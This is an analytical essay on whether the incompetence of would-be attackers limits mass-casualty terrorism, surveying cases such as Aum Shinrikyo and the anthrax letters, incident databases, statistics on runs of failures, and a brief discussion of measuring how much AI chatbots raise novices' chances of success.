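# Does the incompetence of would-be attackers limit catastrophic misuse?

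## The incompetence argument and the case against it

The incompetence argument is the claim that catastrophic misuse will stay rare because the people who want to commit it are bad at carrying it out. Catastrophic misuse here means using a technology to try to kill or injure many people at once. The argument grew out of writing on terrorism in the decade after 11 September 2001, when American officials expected more attacks on that scale but mostly saw small, botched plots. The same reasoning now appears in debates about engineered diseases and artificial intelligence, where the worry is that a cheap tool might supply the skill that attackers have so far lacked.

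### The inept plotter

In June 2007 American prosecutors announced a plot to blow up fuel tanks and part of a pipeline at John F. Kennedy airport in New York. The US attorney called it "one of the most chilling plots imaginable", and a senator compared it with 9/11. Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, called it ridiculous in *Portrait of the Modern Terrorist as an Idiot* (2007), a column for Wired. He pointed out that the plotters never obtained explosives, or even a current map of the airport, and that the explosion they imagined could not have happened. Other plotters of the period looked no more competent. Six men who planned to shoot soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey took a video of their weapons practice to a shop for copying, and the clerk called the police. A group in Miami that talked of destroying the Sears Tower in Chicago had no weapons, money or skill.

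Schneier mostly criticized how the press and officials responded to the plots. He argued that attackers need competence to carry out an attack but not to cause terror, because news coverage spreads the fear. Officials then used that fear to promote identity cards and mass eavesdropping, although ordinary police work had caught the plotters. Informants or undercover agents had helped advance several of the plots, so it was unclear how dangerous the men would have been on their own. Schneier wanted counterterrorism to focus on intelligence, investigation and emergency response, which help whatever the tactic or target.

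In *Most Terrorists Lack Training, Expertise* (Byman 2010), an article for The Atlantic, the security scholar Daniel Byman and Christine Fair described the Taliban's suicide bombers as the worst in the world. Half of them killed only themselves, a rate that had not improved in five years and hundreds of attempts. Education did not seem to help. One of the two men who attacked Glasgow airport in 2007 was a doctor and the other was studying for a doctorate, but they destroyed only their own vehicle. Byman and Fair attributed such failures to a lack of operational know-how, which a degree does not supply.

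The "one in two" figure agrees with two counts from 2007. Terrorism Monitor's *The Taliban Fedayeen* (2007) traced 57 suicide bombings in Afghanistan up to the middle of June that year and found 26 in which only the bomber died; the share for 2006 was 43 per cent. *Suicide Attacks in Afghanistan (2001-2007)* (2007), a study by the UN mission in Afghanistan (UNAMA) that Fair coordinated and largely drafted, found that 61 of the 123 attacks in 2006 killed somebody other than the attacker, as did 39 of the 77 in the first half of 2007. Those attacks killed about five people each. The "one in two" figure is a failure rate per attempt and a poor guide to total harm. Deaths rose from 76 in the first half of 2006 to 193 in the first half of 2007, as the number of attacks nearly doubled.

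In 2012, Mueller and Stewart published a fuller, scholarly version of the argument, *The Terrorism Delusion*. They examined 50 cases of Islamist terrorism aimed at the United States that had come to light since 9/11. In only seven did anyone commit or attempt violence. In another 24, by their classification, the authorities had essentially created the plot or played a major part in advancing it. Nobody had set off even a primitive bomb in the country, and the roughly 16 people killed were all shot. The researchers who wrote up the individual cases repeatedly used words such as "incompetent", "amateurish" and "foolish".

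All these writers wanted a calmer and better-aimed response to terrorism, and none of them held that every attacker is inept. Schneier expected that "some will prove more capable". Byman and Fair contrasted the bunglers with Mohamed Atta, the careful, well-trained leader of the 9/11 hijackers. They proposed spending less on guarding ports, in which terrorists had shown little interest, and more on training the police and airport staff likely to meet an unskilled attacker. Mueller and Stewart accepted that a few of the plotters, if left alone, could eventually have done serious damage on a small scale. In a post after a car bomb failed in Times Square in 2010, the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, wrote that the point was "not that all terrorists are incompetent" but that the United States was fortunate to have weak enemies and did itself most of the harm by overreacting.

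### The argument in steps

As a forecast about catastrophe, the incompetence argument therefore makes a stronger claim than the people it draws on do. It depends on a distinction between intent and capability, which everyday speech tends to blur. Intent is the wish to cause a given kind of harm, strong enough to act on. Capability is everything else an attack requires: knowledge, skill, materials, money, organisation and secrecy. Competence here means the part of capability that lies in the attackers themselves, which is their knowledge, their skill and their ability to plan and keep secrets. In these terms, the argument runs as follows.

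1. People who have tried to kill on a mass scale have mostly failed. The next section goes through the cases, Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that attacked the Tokyo subway in 1995, among them. The section after that is about how much a record of this kind can prove.
2. They failed for want of competence. The rival explanations are that the police stopped them, that they lacked materials or money, that luck went against them, or that they never wanted mass casualties very much. These come under "Why attackers fail" and "Is harm limited by ability or by desire?".
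3. The causes of their incompetence will persist. Three sections bear on this premise: one on the link between motive and skill, one on what attackers did when earlier tools became cheap, and one on controlled trials of how much AI helps beginners.
4. So catastrophic misuse will stay rare. The last two sections take up this conclusion, first by working out how a measured gain in skill translates into risk.

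The conclusion also depends on the number of people who try not growing much, an assumption that proponents seldom state. At a constant failure rate, more attempts lead to more harm, as the Afghan figures illustrate.

Byman and Fair themselves were less confident in the third premise than the argument requires. They attributed the difference between Atta and his successors to aptitude and training, and Atta had spent months training in Afghanistan with help from al-Qaeda's senior leaders. They concluded that the United States should root out the group's havens in Pakistan to keep terrorists "as inept as most of them naturally are". On their account, ineptitude is partly a result of policy and could go away.

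### Capability as a ceiling

Schneier also wrote one of the plainest statements of the opposing view, *Our Security Models Will Never Work* (2013). He argues that technology multiplies the force one person can exert. Society has coped so far because no attacker could do enough damage to bring it down, so governments could wait and punish people afterwards. But the damage one person or a small group can do keeps growing, and the means become easier to obtain. In his words, "today's Ph.D. theses are tomorrow's high-school science-fair projects". He accepts that bans and surveillance keep dangerous technologies from amateurs better than from professionals, but no security is perfect. His best answer was resilience, meaning systems that can survive a large attack, and even that might only delay the problem.

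On this view, capability limits harm. Attackers, or at least the worst of them, do as much damage as they can, and the record of past attacks is reassuring because they have not been capable of much. When capability becomes easier to acquire, attackers can do more harm, and the record is no longer a good guide because it predates the change.

Schneier added a point about numbers. As it becomes easier for one member of a group to destroy the group, and as the group grows, the odds that somebody does it approach certainty. Suppose that each of *N* people has the same small chance *p* of causing a catastrophe in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them does so is then

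1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

With *N* at eight billion and *p* at one in a hundred billion, this comes to about 8 per cent a year. With *p* at one in a billion, it is more than 99.9 per cent. These values of *p* are invented, and real people differ enormously in both means and motive, so the calculations show only how sharply the answer depends on *p*, which nobody can observe directly.

That probability has two parts, since a person must both want the catastrophe and be able to cause it. *Was New York City Lucky?*, a New Republic commentary on the Times Square attempt, argued that terrorists are weak because people who are mass murderers at heart are rare, and it is very rare for such a person also to be able to carry out a complex, technically demanding plot. It also warned against relying on their incompetence for protection. If we are protected because few people are both murderous and skilled,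 then anything that spreads skill widely increases their number, even if no one becomes more murderous. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, took up this concern in a 2026 essay.

The tool now at the centre of the discussion is the large language model, or LLM, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Developers train it on great quantities of text, and it can answer questions and give advice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment to which more than a hundred experts contributed, notes that several developers released new models with additional safeguards because they could not rule out that the models might help novices develop biological weapons. Safeguards are measures that stop an AI system from helping with harmful tasks, such as trained refusals, filters and the monitoring of accounts. A novice, in studies of the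 question, is a participant with little or no training in the field under test. (In writing about AI, "capabilities" usually means what a model can do. Here the word refers to the attacker.)

What matters for the ceiling is how much the tool adds, and the name for that is uplift: the increase in a person's chance of completing a harmful task that comes from a given tool, compared with what the person could already use. The comparison is essential. A chatbot that repeats what a search engine would have found in the same time gives no uplift, however alarming its answers look on the page. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, complain that tests of AI models rarely include this baseline. They propose a ratio,

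*U* = (performance of people with AI) / (performance of people without it),

in which the people without AI keep their search engines and other ordinary tools. If 5 novices in 100 finish a task unaided and 15 in 100 finish it with the model, *U* is 3. It is also 3 if the numbers are 1 and 3, although the second model has added two successes per hundred people and the first has added ten, so the ratio needs the underlying rates beside it. Where nobody succeeds unaided, the ratio has zero underneath and becomes infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat that result as a flag that the tool has turned people who could not do the task at all into people who can, and say that it calls for the closest scrutiny.

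### Few people want it

Both views so far assume that a fair number of people are trying to cause a catastrophe, or would try if they could. A third view is that mass-casualty attacks are rare because hardly anybody wants to commit one, and that attackers' incompetence is incidental.

In *Why Aren't There More Terrorist Attacks?*, published in 2010 between the two essays already described, Schneier remarked that a simple attack is fairly easy, so its rarity needs explaining. He gave three reasons. Plots are harder to organise than films suggest. There are far fewer terrorists than political rhetoric implies, which mattered "even more". And small attacks no longer served the purposes of a group like al-Qaeda, which after 9/11 needed something spectacular to impress its supporters. Only the first reason is about competence. Schneier also observed that the successful attacks in the United States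 were largely the work of people operating by themselves. Such lone actors, who plan and carry out attacks without an organisation, have fewer confederates to give the plan away, but also nobody to supply the skills they lack.

The essayist Gwern Branwen, in *More effective ways to kill = terrorists are stupid*, notes that terrorists often spend considerable resources on difficult and exotic methods, prepare badly, and typically kill almost nobody, while passing over simpler methods that would kill more. Either they are remarkably stupid or killing is not their main aim, and Gwern favours the second explanation. The distinction matters because a group that attacks for publicity or comradeship may have little use for a tool that raises the death toll.

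Even the Taliban's bombers fit this view in part. Terrorism Monitor reported that Afghan officials blamed the poor results on the recruits, many of them coerced, mentally ill or very young. But it also found that the Taliban sent bombers against well-defended military targets and tried to avoid massacring the Afghan civilians whose support it sought. The statistic that Byman and Fair made famous does not show whether a bomber who killed nobody else at the gate of an army base was clumsy or had a hard target.

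Many writers combine the explanations. Brian Jenkins of the research organisation RAND, in a line that Foreign Affairs reprinted, said of American plotters that "their numbers remain small, their determination limp, and their competence poor". It begins to matter which of the three prevents attacks when a new tool improves competence without changing the other two. Harm should then rise if incompetence was the limit, but if few people wanted to cause harm, few will use the tool for it. Incompetence could also continue to limit harm, but only if plotters failed because of something the tool does not fix, such as impulsiveness or an inability to keep a secret.

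## What happened in attempted mass-casualty attacks

Most of the attempts cited as evidence that attackers are incompetent involved unconventional (chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear) weapons. These attempts are few, and they achieved little for different reasons. Some attackers could not make the weapon they wanted. Police or soldiers stopped others before anyone could tell how skilled they were, and at least one attacker may not have been trying to kill many people.

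### Aum Shinrikyo

Few groups that have attempted a mass-casualty attack had as much money or scientific talent as Aum Shinrikyo. Shoko Asahara founded the sect in 1984. According to ABC News' *30 years after deadly Tokyo subway gassing*, it had more than 10,000 followers in Japan and 30,000 in Russia and elsewhere at its peak, and it earned money from donations, yoga classes and health-food businesses. In a 2026 article for the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the terrorism analyst Peter Bergen puts the donations in the hundreds of millions of dollars. Asahara's closest aides included doctors, lawyers and scientists from Japan's best universities.

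The sect also clearly wanted to cause mass death. Asahara justified killing as a virtue, predicted an apocalypse that only true believers would survive, and wanted to bring it about sooner. According to *A Review of the Question of WMD Terrorism*, a retrospective from the University of Maryland, he hoped to start a war between Japan and the United States and to topple the Japanese government.

Aum's scientists worked on chemical and biological weapons. Philipp Bleek's *CNS Issue Brief* calls the biological programme the most extensive yet uncovered outside a government. It failed repeatedly and caused no known deaths, but the chemical programme did kill people. In June 1994 members released sarin, a nerve agent, in the city of Matsumoto, where judges were about to rule on a land dispute involving the sect, killing eight people and injuring more than 140. On 20 March 1995 five members released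 sarin on rush-hour trains converging on Kasumigaseki, Tokyo's government district. The Japan Times (2020) gives the toll as 14 dead and more than 6,000 injured.

Other accounts give 13 deaths, which was correct until 2020. Thirteen victims had died by the end of 1996, and the fourteenth, Sachiko Asakawa, died on 10 March 2020 after 25 years bedridden with severe brain damage. Some later works, including Bergen's article, still give 13.

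The police were slow to act. In 1989, members of the sect had murdered a lawyer who opposed it, along with his wife and baby son. A lawyer for the victims of the subway attack told ABC News that a botched investigation had failed to link the sect to its earlier crimes. Officers raided Aum's headquarters two days after the attack. Prosecutors eventually indicted 192 people, and Japan hanged Asahara and 12 others in 2018. Police action ended the weapons programmes, but the biological programme had produced nothing by then because the group lacked the ability, despite having scientists, money and several years to work.

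Bergen draws a fairly reassuring lesson from this. He argues that if terrorists with real scientific knowledge and large funds could kill only 13 people in a crowded subway, they had not built a true weapon of mass destruction. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Yuki, Hough and colleagues, 2011), the fullest history of the programmes, is less reassuring. The study was led by the former US Navy secretary Richard Danzig and draws on interviews and correspondence with former leaders of the sect. It compares dealing with such groups to Russian roulette, in a line also quoted by its publisher, the think tank CNAS (2011): "Many chambers in the gun prove to be harmless, but some chambers are loaded." Bleek adds that repeated failure did not deter the sect, and that getting away with its early crimes emboldened it. He suggests treating a failed attack as a possible warning of a more successful one.

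The Tokyo attack did not achieve what Asahara wanted. But it was Aum's second lethal sarin attack in nine months, which a tally would omit if it simply listed Aum as "failed".

### The anthrax letters

Weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, somebody posted letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and two US senators. Twenty-two people fell ill and five of them died. After an investigation involving more than 10,000 interviews, the Justice Department closed the case in February 2010, concluding that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the US Army's infectious-disease research institute, had planned and carried out the attacks alone. Ivins had killed himself in July 2008, as the FBI was preparing charges, so no court tested the evidence against him.

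Some experts doubted the finding, and the FBI asked for an outside review of its science. According to the National Academies' *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings* (2011), the reviewers concluded that laboratory evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from. CIDRAP News' *NRC* (2011) reported that the genetic similarities were consistent with a link to material in Ivins's custody, but that the FBI had not definitively explored other explanations. The FBI replied that its case had always depended on the whole investigation. The reviewers also found it difficult to say what skills the sender had needed, so this case provides limited evidence about attackers' competence.

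If the FBI was right, the attacker was a professional with years of training and access to a secure laboratory. Very few known attackers fit that description. Markus Binder works at START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland that keeps databases of these incidents. He concludes in *Foundational Datasets* (2025) that non-state attackers very rarely do sophisticated biological work, and that it is confined to criminal cases involving insiders.

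Bergen remarks that Ivins, a leading expert, killed about a tenth as many people as an untrained gunman did in an Orlando nightclub in 2016. This comparison suggests that weapons of this kind are ineffective only if both men wanted to kill as many people as they could. *Going Viral*, an article on bioterrorism after COVID-19 from the Combating Terrorism Center, argues that the letters were meant at least partly to exploit people's fear of disease and disrupt society, which they did. The number of deaths, five, may therefore be a poor measure of whether the sender failed.

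### Al-Qaeda and the Islamic State

Al-Qaeda's leaders were interested in unconventional weapons and exaggerated what they had. Before the 11 September attacks, Osama bin Laden met Sultan Bashiruddin Mahmood, a scientist whom Pakistan had dismissed from its nuclear programme in 1999 for his militant views. Bin Laden told him that al-Qaeda had material for a nuclear bomb. Bergen considers this almost certainly false and thinks the group had probably bought radioactive waste. In November 2001 bin Laden told a Pakistani journalist that al-Qaeda had chemical and nuclear weapons as a deterrent. In 2003 a militant Saudi cleric gave religious approval for using such weapons against American civilians.

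Al-Qaeda's idea came to nothing, though it caused alarm in Washington, where Vice President Dick Cheney began travelling with a biohazard suit. It is hard to say how far a lack of skill was responsible, because the United States invaded Afghanistan in October 2001 and al-Qaeda lost the bases where it might have pursued the idea.

Its Iraqi affiliate, al-Qaeda in Iraq, did carry out chemical attacks, setting off a series of crude bombs meant to spread chlorine from late 2006 to the middle of 2007. Charles Faddis, who ran the CIA's operations against the network, told Bergen that the blasts were killing people but the chlorine was not. Meanwhile, American forces killed or captured many of the people responsible. The bombs had already disappointed their makers as chemical weapons before the network lost these members, so both a lack of skill and military action help explain why the campaign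 ended.

The Islamic State, which grew out of that affiliate, had resources closer to those of a government. In 2014 it seized much of Syria and Iraq. It had about 30,000 fighters and at one point could tax a population larger than New York City's. It used chlorine bombs dozens of times against Iraqi and Kurdish forces, and between 2015 and 2017 it made mustard gas, a weapon used in the First World War. Bergen judges the chemical weapons programme not much more sophisticated than its predecessor's. He considers it strong evidence that the barriers were high, because the group failed to produce an effective weapon of mass destruction despite having 40,000 foreign recruits and a population it could tax.

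Binder is less dismissive. He finds that insurgents' chemical weapons, and their ways of using them, have become more sophisticated over the past 40 years, and he complains that researchers have confused insurgent with terrorist use for decades. Of the 284 attacks and attempted attacks in START's data, at least 122 took place amid an active insurgency. The difference affects what counts as failure, because insurgents who use gas on a battlefield may want to frighten soldiers or slow an advance, which they can do while killing very few people. The Islamic State's programme fell far short of mass casualties, but some of its attacks may have served their purpose.

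### Ricin plots and Times Square

Ricin, a poison from castor beans, often appears in plots but is seldom used in attacks. Bergen describes three jihadist cases. Kamel Bourgass, a militant with links to al-Qaeda, tried to produce it in Britain in 2003. An Islamic State supporter from Tunisia tried to produce it in 2018 while living in Cologne. In 2025 police in the Indian state of Gujarat arrested a doctor who was carrying castor-bean material and had links to the Islamic State's Afghan branch. None of the three used the poison on anyone.

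Bergen takes these plots as further evidence that terrorists could do little with unconventional weapons. They are at least as good evidence of police work, since all three ended before any attack took place. *CBRN Terrorism Interdictions (1990-2016) and Areas for Future Inquiry*, a study of plots that the authorities stopped, found that searches and surveillance often uncovered them. In other cases, public sources do not show how the authorities discovered the plots.

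Some plotters gave up without being caught. Binder's data include 32 abandoned plots, and in 12 of these the plotters went on to plan an attack with conventional weapons. One cell's plots ended in three different ways. In 2017 this cell, based in Sydney and directed by an Islamic State controller in Syria, dropped a plan for a chemical attack and tried to place a bomb on an airliner. When that failed, it returned to a chemical plan, which the authorities then stopped.

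Faisal Shahzad, an American citizen born in Pakistan, had a business degree and had trained with the Pakistani Taliban. On 1 May 2010 he left a car bomb in Times Square, one of the busiest parts of New York. It did not explode. Street vendors noticed smoke and alerted the police, and federal agents arrested Shahzad two days later on a plane about to leave for Dubai. He pleaded guilty, and a judge sentenced him to life in prison.

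Of the cases here, Shahzad's fits the incompetence argument best. Unlike many of the plotters in Mueller and Stewart's cases, he had no informant or undercover officer helping him. He kept his plan secret until the day of the attack, and nobody disputes that he wanted to kill people. He had been to a training camp but still lacked the skill to make the bomb work.

### Attacks that succeeded

On 11 September 2001, nineteen members of al-Qaeda hijacked four airliners and killed nearly 3,000 people in New York, Washington and Pennsylvania. The plotters prepared for more than two years. They moved people and money across several countries, trained their pilots at American flight schools and coordinated four teams on one morning. The 9/11 Commission, the official American inquiry, estimated that the operation cost between $400,000 and $500,000, a small fraction of what Aum had to spend. The CIA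 had warned during the spring and summer that al-Qaeda was planning something large, possibly in the United States, but nobody stopped the plot. Even this attack did not go entirely to plan, as passengers fought back on the fourth aircraft and it crashed in a field.

In 1993 a group led by Ramzi Yousef bombed the World Trade Center, killing six people but leaving the towers standing. Yousef's uncle, Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, later planned the September 11 attacks, which destroyed the towers. Anyone counting failed mass-casualty attacks in the mid-1990s would have had good reason to include the 1993 bombing.

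Other well-planned attacks of the period included the 1998 bombings of two American embassies in East Africa, which killed 224 people, and the 2002 bombing of nightclubs in Bali, which killed 202. Bergen and Swati Pandey studied the education of 79 people responsible for five attacks: these two, the World Trade Center attacks of 1993 and 2001, and the London bombings of 2005. All of the masterminds had university degrees. More than half of the 79 had attended university, and more than half of those had studied science or a technical subject, most often engineering.

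Bergen cites his study with Pandey to show that militant groups attract people who could understand a new technology. The study is weaker evidence that education makes attackers succeed, because they chose five major attacks and did not compare them with failed ones. The doctor and the doctoral student who attacked Glasgow airport would have raised the average education in a sample of failed attackers.

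A competent attack does not need a large organisation. In April 1995, Timothy McVeigh, an army veteran with one main accomplice, killed 168 people with a truck bomb in Oklahoma City. A month earlier, Aum Shinrikyo, which had laboratories and tens of thousands of followers, had killed about a twelfth as many people in its attack on the Tokyo subway.

None of these attacks depended on a chemical or biological weapon. The failures and successes therefore differ in the weapons used as well as in the people, so the difference in outcomes cannot be attributed to competence alone. Nobody knows, for example, how Mohamed Atta and the other hijackers would have done with Aum's biological programme.

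### Counting the incidents

Several researchers have tried to count attacks with unconventional weapons. Their totals vary a good deal, mostly because they count different things.

Seth Carus of the US National Defense University compiled *Bioterrorism and Biocrimes* (1998, revised until 2001), one of the earliest systematic lists of cases from the twentieth century. Carus defines bioterrorism as the threat or use of biological agents for political, religious, ecological or other ideological ends, whether or not the aim was to frighten anybody. He wanted to include groups that see mass killing as an end in itself or hope to keep an attack secret. The list also includes cases in which someone only acquired an agent or showed an interest in one.

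The Global Terrorism Database covers all kinds of terrorism since 1970. *Changing patterns in chemical terrorism 1970–2021* (Castro-Delgado, Campillo Palma and colleagues, 2025) uses it to count chemical attacks, and *Bioterrorism* (Tin, Sabeti and Ciottone, 2022) uses it to count biological ones. The first paper explains that the database includes an incident only if it meets two of three conditions: it has a political, economic, religious or social goal, it is intended to coerce or intimidate, and it falls outside legitimate warfare.

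START also keeps a database of events involving unconventional weapons. *A Descriptive Analysis of the Use of Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Weapons* (Tin, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) lists its three criteria: the event must be intentional, it must involve violence or the plan or threat of violence, and the perpetrators must act independently of any state. The database excludes purely criminal events but includes plots that never reached an attack. Binder's report describes the newest version.

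| Source | What it counts | Years | Incidents | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carus | Biological agents, ideological motive, including threats and possession | 1900–2000 | 54 alleged | 27 substantiated |
| Tin and colleagues (2022) | Biological attacks by terrorists | 1970–2019 | 33 | 9 deaths, 806 injuries |
| Castro-Delgado and colleagues | Chemical attacks by terrorists | 1970–2021 | 353 | 78% caused some damage |
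| Tin and colleagues (2023) | All unconventional weapons, including plots and threats | 1990–2020 | 565 | 980 deaths, 7,649 injuries |
| Binder | The same database, updated | 1990–2024 | 593, of which 284 attacks or attempts | 546 deaths from the agents themselves |

The last two rows come from the same database, but the one covering the longer period has far fewer deaths, probably because Tin and colleagues counted everyone who died in an event, while Binder counted only deaths from the chemical or biological agent. According to Faddis, everyone killed in al-Qaeda in Iraq's chlorine bombings died from the explosions, so counting only deaths from the agent would exclude them all.

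Injury counts are even less certain. Binder gives a worldwide minimum of 5,845 over 35 years, fewer than the Japanese press reports for the Tokyo attack alone. The 806 injuries from biological attacks can also mislead, because most of them probably date from 1984, when the Rajneeshee cult made about 750 people ill in Oregon. The cult wanted to keep residents from voting in a local election, and nobody died.

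The number of biological incidents depends heavily on the threshold for counting one. *Going Viral* finds 38 in the Global Terrorism Database, while Tin and colleagues find 33 for the same years. *Going Viral* also finds 107 in an older START database that includes plots. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* cites a list of 42 between 1972 and 2014, of which only the anthrax letters killed anyone. Such attacks are very rare by any of these counts. The 38 incidents are about one in 5,000 recorded terrorist attacks, and *Going Viral* finds no evidence of a successful mass-casualty attack with a contagious disease.

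Chemical attackers can look competent or incompetent depending on how "success" is defined. Castro-Delgado and colleagues report that 78 per cent of chemical attacks succeeded, in the sense that they did some damage. In Binder's data, the agent is known to have killed anybody in only 65 of the 284 attacks and attempts (23 per cent), although the number of such deaths is unknown in another 28.

These results support the first premise of the incompetence argument for unconventional weapons. Carus concluded that some people certainly wanted to cause mass casualties with biological agents but lacked the capability. His cases end in December 2000, nine months before the anthrax letters, but later data have not overturned his conclusion. Binder finds that non-state attackers generally lack significant chemical or biological skill. Binder's evidence on individuals is patchy because START could not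 establish the education of 393 of the 541 people in its database of attackers.

*A Review of the Question of WMD Terrorism* recalls that after Aum and the anthrax letters, several prominent officials and political scientists predicted a mass-casualty attack with an unconventional weapon within five or ten years. No such attack followed within that time. Binder's data show a general decline in events since about 2000, interrupted by the Islamic State's campaign. The last year with more than ten events of any type was 2017, and since 2021 all the recorded attacks have taken place in Ukraine and Russia. Carus nevertheless objected to dismissing the danger, and blamed that attitude for American intelligence's failure to notice Aum. In *CBRN Terrorism*, Binder and Ackerman (2023) warn the authorities against exaggerating the threat but think that new technology might increase it.

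The evidence above largely leaves out ordinary crime. START has begun a separate list of criminal cases, most of them from 2014 to 2023, and the first 71 caused at least 64 deaths and 3,180 injuries. START's database of attackers includes 12 individuals whose plots each killed five or more people. Those plots killed 203 people in all, an average of about 17 each, which is more than Aum killed in the Tokyo subway. All 12 individuals had a criminal motive, and START could confirm an advanced education for only one. Binder cautions that some of the largest casualty counts in the criminal cases were unintended and resulted from ignorance or indifference.

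## What a record of failures can and cannot show

Most attempts at mass killing with unconventional weapons have failed, and the incompetence argument is that later attempts will fail too. The record of past attempts is limited evidence for this because it is short, leaves out many plots, and mostly predates the tools that now cause concern.

### Small numbers

There is a standard way to work out what a record with no successes can rule out. Suppose that *n* attempts have all failed, and that each had the same chance *p* of succeeding, independently of the others. A run of *n* failures then has probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The usual convention is to reject any *p* that gives the run less than a 5 per cent chance. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, apply this to small medical trials in which no patient has come to harm.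 The highest rate that survives, known as the 95 per cent upper bound, is

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

For *n* above about 30, this is very close to 3/*n*, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons who were reporting series of keyhole operations without any deaths, since a complication a surgeon has not yet seen can still happen.

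After 20 failures in a row, the 95 per cent upper bound on the success rate is 15 per cent by the 3/*n* approximation and 14 per cent by the exact formula. Twenty failures are therefore compatible with a true success rate of about one in seven. At one attempt a year, that rate would produce a successful attack about every seven years on average.

The real numbers are not much larger. The Global Terrorism Database lists 33 biological attacks from 1970 to 2019. Together they killed nine people, so none killed as many as ten. If all 33 had been attempts at mass killing, the upper bound on the success rate would be about 9 per cent. But some, such as the Rajneeshee cult's, were not, and excluding them makes *n* smaller and the bound higher. Steph Batalis, a researcher at Georgetown University, puts the number of biological attacks in all of history even lower, at under a couple of dozen. In Transformer's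 2026 article *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, Batalis says this makes it very hard to tell whether lack of knowledge is what prevents attacks.

A short record may also fail to reveal that attackers have become more likely to succeed. If a new tool raised the chance of success from 1 per cent to 5 per cent per attempt, the probability that the next 20 attempts would all fail would drop from 0.82 to 0.36. So more than a third of the time, the results would give observers no reason to think that anything had changed.

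| Straight failures | 95% upper bound on success rate | Probability of the run at a 1% rate | Probability of the run at a 5% rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 0.82 | 0.36 |
| 60 | 4.9% | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 0.37 | 0.006 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 0.05 | less than 0.000001 |

A run of failures can end simply because the success rate was never zero. Mueller and Stewart's 2012 list of plots included no successful bombing in the United States. In April 2013, two brothers set off two bombs at the Boston Marathon, killing three people and injuring hundreds. The list was accurate, and plotters need not have become more skilled in the meantime.

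### Which failures get counted

These calculations depend on the record being a fair sample of attempts, which it is not. Dahl (2011) noted in *The Plots that Failed* that nobody had tried to compile a comprehensive list of unsuccessful plots, at least outside the classified literature. The public lists rely heavily on arrests, prosecutions and news reports, so they leave out plots that nobody noticed.

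Mueller and Stewart (2015), in *Terrorism, counterterrorism, and the Internet*, extended their American list to 61 cases and sorted them by how far each had gone. Three involved only a conspiracy or connection that might have grown into a plot. The authorities disrupted another 18 plots, some of them embryonic, and in 32 more they had essentially created the plot or done a great deal to advance it. Only eight cases led to violence or an attempt at it. Four of those eight attacks killed a total of 19 people, and a fifth injured nine. The four deadly attacks make up about 7 per cent of all 61 cases, but half of those in which the attackers got as far as trying. Eight cases are too few for a firm rate, but most of the other 53 provide little evidence of what the plotters could have done.

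Sting cases provide the least evidence of how competent attackers are. In a typical sting, an informant or undercover agent befriends a suspect, helps to develop a plan and sometimes supplies a fake bomb, which will not explode however skilled the suspect is. In *An Exaggerated Threat* (2012), an essay for Cato Unbound, the political scientist Risa Brooks counted 18 plots that reached some degree of readiness between September 2001 and the end of 2010. In 12 of them, an informant or agent was involved before the plotters had chosen a target or looked for weapons. Brooks accepts that the suspects were commonly willing to commit violence, but argues that many of the plots might never have gone beyond talk without help.

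Other counts support Brooks on how common the practice was. In *Estimating the Prevalence of Entrapment in Post-9/11 Terrorism Cases*, Norris and Grol-Prokopczyk (2015) examined 580 American terrorism prosecutions, 317 of which involved an informant or undercover agent. They estimated that only about 9 per cent of the jihadist cases, and 5 per cent of the jihadist cases with informants, had probably thwarted a genuine threat. The journalist Trevor Aaronson found that 49 of 158 defendants charged after FBI stings had joined plots that an agent provocateur had started (BuzzFeed News, *How The FBI Invents Terror Plots To Catch Wannabe Jihadis*). Aziz (2023), who compiled 646 federal cases against Muslims, adds that prosecutors used defendants' old social media posts to show that they were predisposed to terrorism, even where an informant or agent had developed and led the plot. Stings therefore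 make would-be attackers look more numerous and less skilled than they are.

Carelessness distorts the record in a similar way. Mueller and Stewart found that plotters who looked for partners online usually ended up in contact with the FBI. Such people enter the record as failures, while somebody who tells no one may enter it only by attacking. Martha Crenshaw, Erik Dahl and Margaret Wilson studied 121 plots between 1993 and 2017 in START's *Jihadist Terrorist Plots in the United States* (2017). True lone actors were behind only 14 per cent of the plots. But 63 per cent of the lone and possibly lone actors carried out the planned act, whatever the number of deaths, compared with about 21 per cent for all 121 plots. A list dominated by people who talked too much will make attackers as a whole look more careless than they are. The 63 per cent is probably too high, though, because lone actors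 who quietly gave up are missing.

Writers disagree most about how much credit the police deserve. Carafano, Zuckerman and McNeill (2011), in *39 Terror Plots Foiled Since 9/11*, a report for the conservative Heritage Foundation, credited the government's intelligence-gathering and information-sharing with nearly all the failures. By 2013 the foundation's *60 Terrorist Plots Since 9/11* listed almost as many plots as Mueller and Stewart had, and concluded that the country needed strong domestic counterterrorism. Mueller and Stewart drew a much calmer conclusion from largely the same history.

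The START study separates the two explanations better than either list. It calls a plot "failed" if the plotters made a mistake or changed their minds, and "foiled" if the police, the public or their own families intervened. About 82 per cent of the plots were at least partly foiled. Only 16 involved any failure in this sense, and only six failed completely without anyone intervening. On these figures, treating every unsuccessful plot as botched would greatly overstate the attackers' incompetence. It would also make their lack of success look more permanent than it is, because plots like those the police stopped could succeed if policing weakened.

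However, six is too low a count of the inept plotters. Of the 114 plots with enough information, the authorities or others discovered 61 while the plotters were still communicating their intentions, and some of those plotters had given themselves away. START codes a plot by who stopped it, even if the plotters' foolishness made it easy to stop. Policing can also cause mistakes. In Mother Jones' *Are Terrorists Dumb?*, published days after the 2010 Times Square attempt, the terrorism scholar Bruce Hoffman said that recent plots had been rushed, and that this might reflect the success of counterterrorism. Brooks similarly argues that plotters need more skill when they have to hide from the police.

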